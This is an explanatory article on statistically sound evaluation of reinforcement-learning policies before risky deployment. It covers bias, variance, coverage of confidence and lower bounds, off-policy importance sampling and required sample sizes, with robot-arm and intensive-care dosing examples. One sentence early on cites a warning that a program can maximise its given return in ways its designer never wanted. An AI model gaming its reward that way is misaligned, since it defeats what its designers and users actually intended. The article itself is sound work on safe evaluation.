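# Unbiased evaluation of reinforcement-learning policies before high-risk deployment: bias, variance and confidence intervals

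## What must be known before a policy is deployed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions from the results of earlier ones. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. Policy evaluation means estimating how well a policy would perform. If the policy is going to set drug doses or move heavy machinery, someone has to make that estimate before it is deployed and also work out how far off the estimate could be, which is usually harder. Statisticians split the possible error into bias and variance, and methods that reduce one often increase the other.

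In *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) asks whether a newly trained policy should be put into service at all. A fictional example is a factory where a robot arm picks parts out of a bin. The factory knows from years of use that the present controller succeeds on 70% of attempts. An engineer has trained a new policy and wants to install it. A dropped part can jam the line, so a worse controller would cost the factory money.

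### The terms of the decision

At each step the robot is in some *state* (its joint angles and the camera image) and takes an *action* (a motor command). A *reward* follows, a number that grades the result. In the factory the reward is 1 when a part lands in the tray and 0 at every other step. One complete run of states, actions and rewards, in this case one attempt at one part, is a *trajectory*, and the sum of its rewards is its *return*. The *expected return*, J, is the average return a policy would earn per trajectory in the real environment:

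J = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

H is the number of steps, and E averages over all the randomness in the starting state, the policy's choices and the environment's responses. With this reward, J is the success rate, so the old controller has J = 0.70. The new policy, whose J is not yet known, is the *target policy*.

The same terms apply in a hospital. Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, trained a policy that sets the dose of a sedative in intensive care. The state is a set of 35 measurements, updated every six hours. The action is a dose, in steps of 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per hour. The reward is −1 when delirium occurs, 1 at the end of a stay without delirium, and 0 otherwise. As is common, they multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor, 0.99, so that distant rewards count a little less.

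J has two problems that no statistical method can fix. First, it is an average, so a policy can have a high J and still fail badly on a few trajectories, unless the reward penalises those failures enough. Second, J is only a sensible measure if the reward is sensible. Thomas warns that a program can maximise the return it was given in ways its designer never foresaw and would not want.

### Bias, variance and mean squared error

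An *estimator* is a procedure that computes an estimate of J, written Ĵ, from a dataset. We judge it by the estimates it would give if the engineer repeatedly collected new datasets of the same size. *Bias* is the difference between the average of these estimates and the true J. *Variance* is the average squared distance of the estimates from their average, and its square root, the *standard error*, measures their spread in the units of J.

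The simplest method is to run the target policy n times and average the returns. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that this average is unbiased. Its error approaches a normal (bell-shaped) distribution as n grows. If single returns have standard deviation σ, the standard error is σ/√n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. For a success rate near 0.80, σ is 0.40, so the standard error is 0.089 with 20 runs and 0.040 with 100.

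A *consistent* estimator converges to the truth as data grow. Consistency and unbiasedness are separate properties, and Thomas gives an example of each combination. The average of n samples from a normal distribution is an unbiased and consistent estimate of the mean. The average plus 1/n is biased at every sample size (by 0.01 when n is 100) but consistent, because 1/n shrinks to zero. The average plus 3 is biased and inconsistent, because the error of 3 remains however large n is. The first sample alone is unbiased but inconsistent, because collecting more data doesn't change it. Unbiasedness by itself is therefore weak grounds for trusting an estimator. The robot's first attempt, scored 0 or 1, is an unbiased estimate of its success rate but should not be the basis for a decision.

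The usual single measure of accuracy is the *mean squared error*, the average of (Ĵ − J)². Write m for the average guess. Then the error splits into two parts:

Ĵ − J = (Ĵ − m) + (m − J)

Square both sides and average over datasets:

E[(Ĵ − J)²] = E[(Ĵ − m)²] + 2(m − J)·E[Ĵ − m] + (m − J)²

The middle term is zero, because guesses deviate from their own average by zero on average. What remains is

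mean squared error = variance + bias²

Suppose the new policy's true value is J = 0.66, which is worse than the old controller's. Estimator A gives 0.56 on half of all datasets and 0.76 on the other half. Its average is 0.66, so its bias is zero. Its standard error is 0.10 and its mean squared error is 0.0100. Estimator B gives 0.71 or 0.75, equally often. Its average is 0.73, so its bias is 0.07. Its standard error is 0.02 and its mean squared error is 0.07² + 0.02² = 0.0053.

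B's mean squared error is little more than half of A's, so B is better for someone who only wants to predict the success rate. But B puts the new policy above 0.70 every time, while A does so half the time, and the small spread of B's estimates does not reveal the problem. This conflict cannot arise between two unbiased estimators. Hanna, Thomas and colleagues (2017) point out in *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* that, without bias, the estimator with the least variance also has the least mean squared error.

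### From an estimate to a deployment rule

Suppose the new policy succeeds on 16 of 20 attempts, giving an estimated success rate of 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the old controller. A policy exactly as good as the old controller would do at least that well in 24% of such tests, and a policy with a true success rate of 0.65 would do so in 12%. If the new policy had instead succeeded on 80 of 100 attempts, the estimate would still be 0.80, but a policy with a true success rate of 0.70 would do at least that well less than 2% of the time. Because the same estimate can be weak or strong evidence of improvement, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, call a high predicted value insufficient and look for a lower bound.

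A *confidence interval* is a range that a procedure computes from data, with the aim of containing the true J in a stated share, 1 − δ, of repeated datasets. The share it actually achieves is its *coverage*. For deployment the lower side matters most, so the useful object is a *lower confidence bound*: a number L, computed from data, that exceeds the true J with probability at most δ. For an average of many returns, the normal approximation gives a rough version at δ = 0.05:

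L = Ĵ − 1.645 × standard error

That comes to 0.653 for the 20 attempts and 0.734 for the 100. (Medical papers mostly report two-sided intervals. The lower end of a 95% interval with equal tails is a 97.5% lower bound, so it is a little stricter than it looks.)

A 95% lower bound on a policy's performance, J, comes from a procedure that, over repeated datasets, produces a bound no higher than J at least 95% of the time. In Thomas's example, an executive asks a researcher for such a bound on a new policy, and the researcher computes 0.8. People often misread this kind of result as meaning that the policy will perform at 0.8 or better with probability 0.95. That is wrong because J is a fixed number that is either at least 0.8 or not.

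**A new policy should be deployed only if the lower bound on its performance at confidence 1 − δ exceeds the baseline b**, the performance it has to beat. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) builds nearly this rule into an algorithm that uses a fifth of the data to choose one candidate policy and the rest to compute the candidate's bound. The algorithm returns the candidate if the bound reaches the baseline and "No Solution Found" otherwise. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes interval estimates as a natural deployment gate, with a narrow interval above the old policy's value as the signal to deploy.

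Suppose the new policy is no better than the baseline, so J ≤ b. The rule approves it only when L > b, which would mean L > J. By the definition of L, this happens with probability at most δ, so the chance of wrongly approving any given policy is at most δ.

A valid lower bound can still lead an evaluator to reject a good policy. A success rate can't be negative, so L = 0 is always a valid lower bound, but an evaluator who used it would never approve anything. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) makes the same point about the interval from 0 to 1, which always contains the true score but is useless. Evaluators need a bound that is both valid and tight, and variance loosens it. In the factory, the 20-attempt bound of 0.653 fails the rule, even though the new policy may well be better. More attempts might raise the bound enough to pass.

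Thomas and co-authors leave the choice of δ and the baseline to the user, who has to judge how much risk the application can bear. The natural baseline is the performance of the existing system, though a factory could reasonably require more than the current 0.70 to cover the cost of switching. The choice of δ can reverse the decision. With 80 successes in 100 attempts, δ = 0.05 gives a bound of 0.734 and the policy passes. At δ = 0.001 the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 3.09, the bound drops to 0.676 and the same policy fails. The user also has to fix δ before seeing the result, because the guarantee treats it as a constant and no longer holds if δ is relaxed afterwards.

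Sometimes the baseline is also an estimate. Bologheanu, Kapral and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy*, compared the 95% lower bound for their learned policy with the average reward of the clinicians' actual decisions. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, used a stricter baseline, the upper end of the clinicians' interval. Their insulin policy was well above it, with an estimated return of 0.0 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.06) against −1.29 (−1.37 to −1.20) for the clinicians. They still want to deploy the policy silently first, to compare it with current practice, and then run a prospective clinical trial.

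### Running the policy, or using data from another one

The 20 attempts in the factory came from running the new policy, the risky step that evaluation was supposed to precede. Evaluating a policy by running it is called *on-policy* evaluation. This is often acceptable for a robot in a test cell, but not everywhere. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the reasons for systems that deal with people: a bad action can harm someone, burden them, or drive them to stop using the system. It contrasts these systems with a program that beat champion human drivers at the racing game Gran Turismo, which could practise extensively in a realistic simulator where a crash does no harm.

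*Off-policy* evaluation avoids the risk by using trajectories that another policy, the *behaviour policy*, produced. In a hospital, the behaviour policy is usually whatever the doctors did. Bologheanu and co-authors had records of 3,051 intensive-care admissions with sepsis, and they explain that they could not just average the recorded rewards because those rewards measure how well the clinicians' policy worked. On their test data, the learned policy and the clinicians chose the same steroid dose range only 59% of the time. An evaluator can reweight the recorded trajectories according to how likely the target policy was to take the same actions (importance sampling), or learn a model or a set of values from the records and compute J from that.

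Old data are also a risk with any evaluation method, because the environment may have changed since they were collected. For example, a robot's joints may have worn down, or a bacterium may have become resistant to a drug. Thomas states explicitly that his guarantees do not account for such changes.

### Two meanings of "bootstrap"

The word "bootstrap" has two unrelated meanings in this literature, and a single study can use both. In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna and colleagues use it for a way of computing confidence bounds. In another paper from the same year, the same three researchers and Thomas use it in the other sense, listing "bootstrapping methods" among biased estimators that cause trouble when someone needs a confidence interval.

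*Value bootstrapping* is a way of estimating J. It estimates the value of a state partly from the estimated value of the next state. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, the estimated value of taking action a in state s is an average over every recorded occasion when that happened:

Q̂(s, a) = average of [reward + V̂(next state)]

V̂ is the estimated value of a state under the target policy, calculated backwards from the last step. Suppose the robot closed its gripper in a certain state four times. Three times the next state was a firm grip, with estimated value 0.9, and once it was a slipping part, with estimated value 0.2. This step gave no reward, so the estimate is (3 × 0.9 + 0.2)/4 = 0.725. If the true value of a firm grip is 0.8, the error carries into this estimate and then into those for earlier states. *Fitted Q-evaluation* also estimates the target policy's value, but it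 uses repeated regression, so it can handle problems with too many states to list.

The *resampling bootstrap*, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, measures the uncertainty of an existing estimate. For the 20 attempts with 16 successes, an evaluator draws 20 attempts from them at random, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator computes the success rate of the new set, does this 2,000 times, and sorts the results. The 100th lowest, 0.65 in this example, is an approximate 95% lower bound. The procedure works with any estimator, including one that uses value bootstrapping. Its bounds are not guaranteed for small samples, because it relies on the observed data being representative.

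### Is it worth avoiding bias?

Lee and colleagues estimated the return of their sedative policy by fitted Q-evaluation and by weighted importance sampling, a form of reweighting, and bootstrapped each estimate to get an interval. The results point in opposite directions.

| Estimator | Learned policy (95% interval) | Clinicians' policy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.390 (0.361 to 0.420) | −0.051 (−0.077 to −0.025) |
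| Weighted importance sampling | −0.475 (−3.197 to 1.222) | 0.283 (0.249 to 0.313) |

The learned policy passes the deployment rule by a wide margin under fitted Q-evaluation but fails under weighted importance sampling, where the interval is so wide that its upper end exceeds 1, the highest possible return. This second interval is nearly useless because reweighting left usable data equivalent to only 3.33 of the 2,531 admissions.

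The narrow interval may not be reliable, because the two methods also give different results for the clinicians, where both intervals are narrow but don't overlap. Unless the methods measured the return differently, at least one of those intervals does not contain the true value. Weighted importance sampling also has some bias, though it is consistent, so this is not a comparison between a biased and an unbiased method. Lee and colleagues concluded that they needed larger samples before going on to prospective studies.

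Hanna and colleagues, in their paper on behaviour policy search, grant that biased estimators sometimes have lower mean squared error, but call them problematic for high-risk applications that require confidence intervals. Wang and colleagues, however, build intervals around a value-bootstrapping estimator and prove that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, the coverage approaches the stated level as data grow. An evaluator with a limited dataset has to know which of these results applies, and decide whether avoiding bias is worth accepting more variance when the decision needs a bound.

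## How bias makes a confidence interval fail

The usual case for unbiased estimators in risky applications rests on a 2017 remark by Hanna and colleagues that biased estimators, even with lower mean squared error, are "problematic for high risk applications requiring confidence intervals". They gave no argument for this. In their extended 2024 version, they wrote more mildly that some applications "may call for unbiased estimators". A few lines of algebra supply the missing argument and also show that a biased estimator does no harm in some cases.

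### The interval surrounds the wrong number

A standard 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The standard error measures how much estimates vary around their own average, m. If the errors are roughly normal, the interval contains m in 95% of repeated datasets. It contains J equally often if the estimator is unbiased, because m then equals J. Bias shifts m away from J, and the interval calculation does not correct for this shift.

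To see how much coverage this costs, write the estimate as

Ĵ = J + bias + SE × Z

where SE is the standard error and Z is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The interval contains J when Ĵ is within 1.96 SE of J. Write k for the bias divided by the standard error. Then the interval contains J when

−1.96 − k ≤ Z ≤ 1.96 − k

and the probability of that is

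coverage = Φ(1.96 − k) − Φ(−1.96 − k)

where Φ(x) is the probability that Z is at most x. Only the ratio k matters. A bias of 0.02 is harmless next to a standard error of 0.2 and ruinous next to one of 0.005.

| Bias ÷ standard error (k) | Coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% |
| 0.1 | 94.9% |
| 0.5 | 92.1% |
| 1 | 83.0% |
| 2 | 48.4% |
| 3 | 14.9% |

Coverage falls slowly at first because a drop in misses on one side of J partly offsets the rise on the other. At k = 0.1, the chance that the whole interval lies above J rises from 2.5% to 3.1%, but the chance that it lies below J falls from 2.5% to 2.0%. By k = 1, the chance that it lies below J is already close to zero and can offset little of any further rise, so coverage drops quickly from there.

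The table comes from survey sampling, whose classical source is Cochran's *Sampling Techniques* (1953). Seastrom, Kaufman and Lee apply it in *Evaluating the Impact of Imputations for Item Nonresponse*, an appendix to the statistical standards of the US National Center for Education Statistics. They treat a ratio of bias to standard error of 0.1 or less as having little effect. Their example is a 1991 survey of recent college graduates, 16.4% of whom did not respond. Education majors made up 10.54% of respondents and 7.79% of nonrespondents. Using only the responses therefore overstates the share of education majors by 0.164 × (10.54 − 7.79) = 0.45 percentage points. This bias is 1.48 standard errors, so a 95% interval misses the true share 32% of the time. The ratio is high even though the bias is small, because the large survey made the standard error small.

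Policy evaluation can produce much higher ratios of bias to standard error. In the sedative study by Lee and colleagues, the two conflicting estimates of the clinicians' return differed by 0.33, with standard errors below 0.02. If both measured the same return, at least one was wrong by more than eight times its standard error, which is far too much to be due to chance.

### Lower mean squared error, worse coverage

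An evaluator who ranks estimators by mean squared error can easily pick one whose intervals fail. Suppose there are two ways to estimate the success rate of the factory's new policy. One is unbiased, with a standard deviation of 0.5 per trajectory. The other has a bias of +0.02 and a standard deviation of only 0.1 per trajectory, perhaps because it relies on a learned model that smooths out most of the noise. With 100 trajectories the standard errors are 0.05 and 0.01, and the mean squared errors are

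unbiased: 0.05² = 0.0025

biased: 0.01² + 0.02² = 0.0005

The biased estimator is five times better on this measure. But its bias is two standard errors, so its 95% interval contains the true success rate only 48% of the time. The interval extends 0.0196 on each side of the estimate and the bias is 0.02, so even an estimate with no sampling error gives an interval that just misses the true rate.

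| Trajectories | Mean squared error, unbiased | Mean squared error, biased | Coverage, biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.01000 | 0.00080 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.00250 | 0.00050 | 48% |
| 225 | 0.00111 | 0.00044 | 15% |
| 400 | 0.00063 | 0.00043 | 2% |
| 600 | 0.00042 | 0.00042 | 0.2% |

The biased estimator has the lower mean squared error up to 600 trajectories, but its interval's coverage gets worse as the number of trajectories grows. The bias stays at 0.02 while the standard error shrinks, so k = 0.2√n keeps growing. More data only narrows the interval around the wrong number. The unbiased estimator's interval has about the right coverage throughout, provided its errors are close to normal, but at 100 trajectories it is five times as wide as the biased estimator's.

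*Deeply-Debiased Off-Policy Interval Estimation* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2021) found this pattern in simulations. Shi and colleagues estimated the value of policies for balancing a pole on a cart and for treating simulated diabetes patients, repeating each experiment 200 times. Two of their estimators had comparable root mean squared error. One included an extra step to reduce bias, and its intervals reached the stated coverage in every setting. The other's intervals were slightly narrower and fell short of the stated coverage. Shi and colleagues conclude that correct coverage is "the first priority" for an interval and that its length comes second.

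### Bias that shrinks as data grow

The bias in the worked example stays the same however much data is collected. This can happen with value bootstrapping if, say, the regression is too simple to represent the true value of a firm grip and settles on 0.9 when the truth is 0.8. Many other biased estimators are consistent, so their bias shrinks as the sample grows. But the interval still fails unless the bias shrinks faster than the standard error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

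At 100 trajectories, the biased estimator has k = 2 and 48% coverage. Increasing the data to 10,000 trajectories reduces the standard error by a factor of 10.

- If the bias is proportional to 1/n, it falls by a factor of 100. Then k drops to 0.2 and coverage recovers to almost 95%.
- If the bias is proportional to 1/√n, k stays at 2 and coverage stays at 48%, however much data the evaluator collects.
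- If the bias is proportional to 1/n^(1/4), k rises to 6.3 and the interval almost never contains J, even though the estimator is consistent.

Shi and colleagues show the effect in a toy problem with three states arranged in a circle, where reaching one of them earns a reward. The estimator they test uses two learned quantities: action values, and ratios that compare how often the target policy visits each state and action with how often these appear in the data. Its bias is on the order of the error in the action values times the error in the ratios. They added noise to the true quantities and made it shrink as the number of recorded steps, N, increased. When the noise was proportional to 1/√N, the product of the errors shrank like 1/N and the 90% intervals were valid. When the noise was proportional to 1/N^(1/4), the product shrank no faster than the standard error and the intervals failed,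 as they did at the even slower rate of 1/N^(1/6). Shi and colleagues expect slow rates to be common in complicated problems where the state has many variables.

More data does not always reduce coverage. In *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (2021), intervals from resampled fitted Q-evaluation came closer to the stated coverage as the number of trajectories rose, though they did less well with only 10. In *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Kostrikov and Nachum (2020) argue that resampling can produce correct intervals from biased estimates, but they acknowledge that the required conditions often fail in practice.

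### Upward and downward bias

For a two-sided interval, an estimate that is too high is as bad as one that is too low. For the deployment rule it's much worse. The rule uses the lower bound L = Ĵ − 1.645 × SE, which fails only when L is above J. Putting in the expression for Ĵ, this happens when Z > 1.645 − k, so

error rate = 1 − Φ(1.645 − k)

Now the sign of k matters. An upward bias of one standard error raises the error rate from 5% to 26%, and a bias of two standard errors raises it to 64%. Moderate biases also do more damage here than they do to a two-sided interval, because there is no second end to compensate. At k = 0.5 a two-sided interval misses 8% of the time, while the lower bound fails 13% of the time. (The survey statisticians' threshold of 0.1 still looks reasonable, since it gives an error rate of 6%.)

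Suppose the factory's new policy is exactly as good as the old controller, with J = 0.70, and the evaluator applies the biased estimator to 100 trajectories. The estimate averages 0.72 and the lower bound averages 0.704. The evaluator approves the policy 64% of the time, although the rule was supposed to limit this to 5%. With 400 trajectories, the approval rate rises to 99%. A stricter δ only delays this failure until the dataset is larger. At δ = 0.01, the evaluator still approves the policy in 37% of datasets of 100 trajectories and 95% of datasets of 400.

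A downward bias of the same size has the opposite effect. With a bias of −0.02 and 100 trajectories, the lower bound exceeds J in only about 0.01% of datasets. The bound is valid but looser than necessary, so the evaluator rejects more good policies. With the same standard error, a policy with J = 0.73 would pass 91% of the time without bias, but passes only 26% of the time with the downward bias. Some evaluators deliberately accept this trade-off, for example by capping large importance weights when returns cannot be negative.

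Bias is likely to be upward when an engineer uses the same learned model to choose a policy and to evaluate it. Engineers often choose a policy because a model rated it above the alternatives, and a policy is more likely to get the top rating if the model overrates it. For example, if ten policies are equally good and the model's ratings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the top rating will be too high by about 0.03 on average.

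### Why the same data do not show the bias

If the evaluator knew the bias, they could correct the interval by subtracting it. They can estimate the variance from the differences among trajectories in the dataset, but they cannot estimate the bias this way, because the bias is m − J and J is the unknown value they are trying to estimate.

One might hope to detect the bias by splitting the dataset in half and comparing the two estimates. But if both halves have the same bias, it cancels:

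(J + bias + noise₁) − (J + bias + noise₂) = noise₁ − noise₂

The resampling bootstrap runs into the same difficulty when the bias comes from a model of the wrong form. An evaluator can draw 2,000 new datasets and compute 2,000 estimates, and all of them will be off by about the same amount. (Bias that depends on the size of the dataset is easier to find, because estimates from small and large subsets will differ systematically.)

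Finding the rest of the bias requires information from outside the estimator. Seastrom and colleagues could calculate the bias in the graduate survey because the colleges supplied the majors of the graduates who had not responded. In policy evaluation, the obvious equivalent is an unbiased estimate from real trajectories. The evaluator subtracts this from the biased estimate, and the difference equals the bias on average.

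This comparison is weakest in exactly the situations where the biased estimator is most attractive. With 100 trajectories for each estimator in the worked example, the difference has a standard error of 0.051, so a bias of 0.02 is lost in the noise. This isn't an accident of the numbers. A biased estimator has the lower mean squared error only as long as

bias² < variance of the unbiased estimator − variance of the biased one

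which means that the bias must be smaller than one standard error of the unbiased estimator. To make a bias of 0.02 stand out by two standard errors, the evaluator would need about 2,600 trajectories for each estimator. By then the unbiased estimator has about a quarter of the biased one's mean squared error, so there is little reason to keep using the biased one.

### What a valid bound requires

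Taken literally, the 2017 remark is too broad, because some biased estimators give perfectly good bounds. If the errors are close to normal and the evaluator has a good estimate of the standard error, a lower bound is valid, or very nearly so, when any one of these holds:

- The bias is zero.
- The evaluator knows that the bias is downward.
- The evaluator knows a limit on the size of the bias and subtracts it from the bound.
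- The bias is small compared with the standard error, at most about a tenth of it.

Knowing a limit is worth more than it might seem. Suppose the evaluator somehow knows that the bias in the worked example is no larger than 0.02 in either direction. Then

L = Ĵ − 0.02 − 1.645 × SE

is a valid 95% lower bound. A two-sided interval with the same allowance extends 0.040 on each side of the estimate at 100 trajectories, compared with 0.098 for the unbiased estimator. It stays the narrower of the two up to about 1,500 trajectories. After that the unbiased estimator wins, because its interval keeps shrinking while the other can never extend less than 0.02 on each side. Most of the trouble with the biased estimator was therefore that the evaluator did not know how large the bias could be.

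*Distributional Shift-Aware Off-Policy Interval Estimation* (2023) derives an upper bound on the bias that arises when the evaluator's model has the wrong form, and includes that bias in the width of the interval. Any method of this kind works only if its upper bound is at least as large as the real bias. If an engineer guesses a bound of 0.02 and the real bias is 0.05, the interval still fails.

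A bias that is small compared with the standard error may not remain so as the evaluator collects more data. Ten times as much data cuts the standard error to about a third, so a bias that was safe to ignore may no longer be.

### Unbiasedness is not enough

Removing the bias puts the centre of the interval in the right place on average, but the width can still be wrong. Suppose the factory changes its reward so that each attempt earns 1, except that one attempt in 100 jams the line and earns −49. Then

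J = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−49) = 0.50

The average return over 100 attempts is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected return. But 37% of datasets of that size contain no jam. In those datasets every return is 1, the estimated standard error is zero, and the "95%" lower bound is 1.00. If the old controller earns 0.70 on the same scale, the evaluator approves a worse policy more than a third of the time. An upward bias of one standard error, with normal errors, would do less harm.

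The cause is that the normal approximation doesn't work for a small sample in which rare events matter a great deal. Hanna and colleagues warn in the 2024 version that bounds based on Student's t-test assume a normally distributed estimate, which is typically false for small datasets. They prove a different bound that avoids this assumption. It is equivalent to applying Hoeffding's inequality, a classical result about averages of bounded quantities. If each trajectory gives an unbiased estimate that lies within a known range of width c, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average of n of them is within

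c × √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of J. For 100 returns between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, this distance is 0.14. Now suppose the trajectories came from another policy and the importance weights can be as large as 50. The reweighted returns can lie anywhere from 0 to 50, so the distance becomes 6.8. The resulting interval is valid, but a success rate lies between 0 and 1 anyway, so the evaluator has learned nothing.

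Shi and colleagues saw both kinds of failure in their simulations. When they combined importance sampling with an inequality of this general type, the intervals were much wider than those from their own method. When they used the resampling bootstrap instead, the intervals did not reach the stated coverage. They attribute this shortfall to dependence between successive steps in the data.

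## Collecting data that allow an unbiased estimate

The most direct way to get an unbiased estimate is to run the target policy and average its returns. The factory can do this in a test cell, with an engineer at the stop button. If the engineer stops an attempt, no one can see what the policy would have done next, so the factory has to decide beforehand how to score stopped attempts. Scoring them all as failures is cautious, because any bias then lowers the estimate.

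### How many runs are enough

*Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that reaching a standard error of ε requires σ²/ε² independent runs, rounded up. With σ = 0.40, as in the factory example, a standard error of 0.02 requires 400 runs.

For deployment, the lower bound also has to clear the baseline. If the new policy's true success rate is 0.80 and the old controller's is 0.70, then 44 runs bring 1.645 standard errors down to about 0.10. The bound then averages about 0.70, so a clearly better policy passes only half the time. To give it a 90% chance of passing, the factory needs

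n = ((1.645 + 1.282) × σ / (J − b))²

where b is the baseline. The 1.282 is there because a normal estimate falls more than 1.282 standard errors short of the truth only 10% of the time.

| True success rate (baseline 0.70) | Runs for a 50% chance of passing | Runs for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 44 | 138 |
| 0.75 | 203 | 643 |
| 0.72 | 1,364 | 4,317 |

A robot arm might make 4,000 attempts in a few days, but other systems are much slower. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, mention the cooling system of a Google data centre, where one step takes five minutes. At that rate, a million steps would take nine and a half years.

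The factory also has to fix the number of runs before it starts. If an evaluator recomputes the bound after every run and stops the first time the policy passes, a bad policy has many chances to pass by luck, and the error rate rises well above δ.

### Rare failures

If a policy fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. To lower it to 1 in 1,000, the factory needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%.

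The rule corrects the lower bound in the earlier jamming example, where 100 attempts without a jam gave a "95%" lower bound of 1.00. Those attempts are still consistent with a jam rate of up to 3%. With a return of −49 for a jam and 1 otherwise, that rate gives a lower bound on J of 1 − 50 × 0.03 = −0.50. The factory would need about 500 attempts without a jam to raise the bound above the old controller's 0.70. A policy that jams once in 1,000 attempts would complete 500 without a jam only 61% of the time. The calculation assumes that no outcome is worse than −49.

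### What logged data must satisfy

If nobody may run the target policy yet, the evaluator has to use logs from another policy, called the behaviour policy. The evaluator usually multiplies each trajectory's return by an importance weight, which is the probability of the trajectory's actions under the target policy divided by their probability under the behaviour policy. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of J if the data meet some conditions.

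The evaluator must know the probability with which the behaviour policy chose each action. Hospital records lack this information because doctors don't write down probabilities. Suppose the old controller used a fast grip on 80% of attempts, but the evaluator assumes 50%. The new policy always uses the fast grip, which succeeds 60% of the time. The correct weight for a fast-grip attempt is 1/0.8 = 1.25, but the evaluator uses 1/0.5 = 2, so the estimated success rate averages 0.8 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.96, or 96%, instead of the true 60%. Evaluators can estimate missing probabilities from the log, but this usually introduces some bias.

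Every action that the target policy might take must also be possible under the behaviour policy. Suppose the new policy picks up 30% of parts by suction, which the old controller never used. Suction succeeds 90% of the time and the fingers 60%, so J = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69. The log contains only finger attempts, each with weight 0.7, and the estimate averages 0.42. That error is at least in the safe direction. But if suction tends to tear the packaging and earns −1 on average, J falls to 0.12 while the estimate stays at 0.42. (The condition can be slightly weaker. Liu and colleagues prove that the behaviour policy may skip an action whose expected return is zero, though an evaluator will rarely know that in advance.)

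Hidden factors are harder to spot. Suppose human operators produced the log and could see which parts were greasy, but the log doesn't record grease. Half the parts are greasy. A careful grip succeeds on 90% of clean parts and 50% of greasy ones, so a policy that always uses it has J = 0.70. If the operators used the careful grip on 90% of clean parts and 10% of greasy ones, most careful-grip attempts involved clean parts, and the estimate averages 0.86. If they did the opposite, it averages 0.54. More data of the same kind would not remove this bias. A program whose inputs are all logged can't cause this problem, which is a good reason to prefer its logs to human ones.

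The environment where the data are collected has to match the one in deployment, including the mix of starting states. A policy that succeeds on 85% of standard parts and 50% of odd-shaped ones has an overall success rate of 81.5% when one part in ten is odd-shaped, but 71% when four in ten are.

Dependence between trajectories need not bias the average, but it makes the standard error wrong. For example, 100 attempts might use parts from ten boxes, with all attempts from the same box succeeding or failing together. The evaluator then has only ten independent observations, and the true standard error is about three times the one calculated by treating all 100 as independent.

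An evaluator who collects data by running the target policy doesn't have to worry about recorded probabilities, missing actions or hidden factors, because every importance weight is 1. Dependence in the data and changes in the environment can still make the result unreliable.

### Keeping training data out of the evaluation

Importance weighting is unbiased for a policy that was fixed before anyone saw the data, but not for one trained on the same trajectories. Suppose the log contains three attempts at each of three grips in some situation, and every grip has a true success rate of 70%. There is a 72% chance that at least one grip succeeded in all three attempts. A training algorithm will tend to choose that grip, and its success rate estimated from the same log will be 100%.

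Using the data to select a policy does similar harm. If an engineer tests 20 candidates that are only as good as the old controller, each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Testing the selected policy on fresh trajectories brings the error rate back to 5%.

Hanna and colleagues apply the same rule to learned models that serve as control variates, terms with a known mean that cancel noise. The model must be independent of the trajectories in the final estimate. This can increase error, since earlier work had found that using all the data both to fit the model and to compute the estimate gives the lowest error in practice. In a 10 × 10 gridworld, a toy problem in which a program moves between squares, they compared a model that was repeatedly refitted to all the data with one that was frozen after ten iterations. The most accurate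 method in the comparison used a frozen model, so following the rule did not increase error in that experiment.

The rule applies to the target policy and to any learned part of the estimator. The policy that collects the data may still learn from earlier trajectories, and this can greatly reduce the number of trajectories the evaluation needs.

### Why the target policy is rarely the best one to run

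*Behaviour policy search*, a term from Hanna and colleagues, means looking for a data-collecting policy that gives a lower-variance estimate than the target policy would. Reweighting the data keeps the estimate unbiased.

Suppose a target policy chooses between two actions. It chooses A with probability 0.99, for a return of 1, and B with probability 0.01, for a return of 100. Its expected return is J = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99. The returns have a standard deviation of about 9.9, so reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 9,700 runs. In 37% of datasets with 100 runs, B never occurs and the estimate is 1.00, about half the true value.

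To remove the variance altogether, every run would have to give the same weighted return, J:

return × (target probability / behaviour probability) = J

Rearranging gives the behaviour policy that achieves this:

behaviour probability = target probability × return / J

These probabilities add up to 1, because J is the sum of the target probabilities times the returns.

| Action | Return | Target probability | Behaviour probability | Weighted return |
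|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.99 | 0.4975 | 1.99 |
| B | 100 | 0.01 | 0.5025 | 1.99 |

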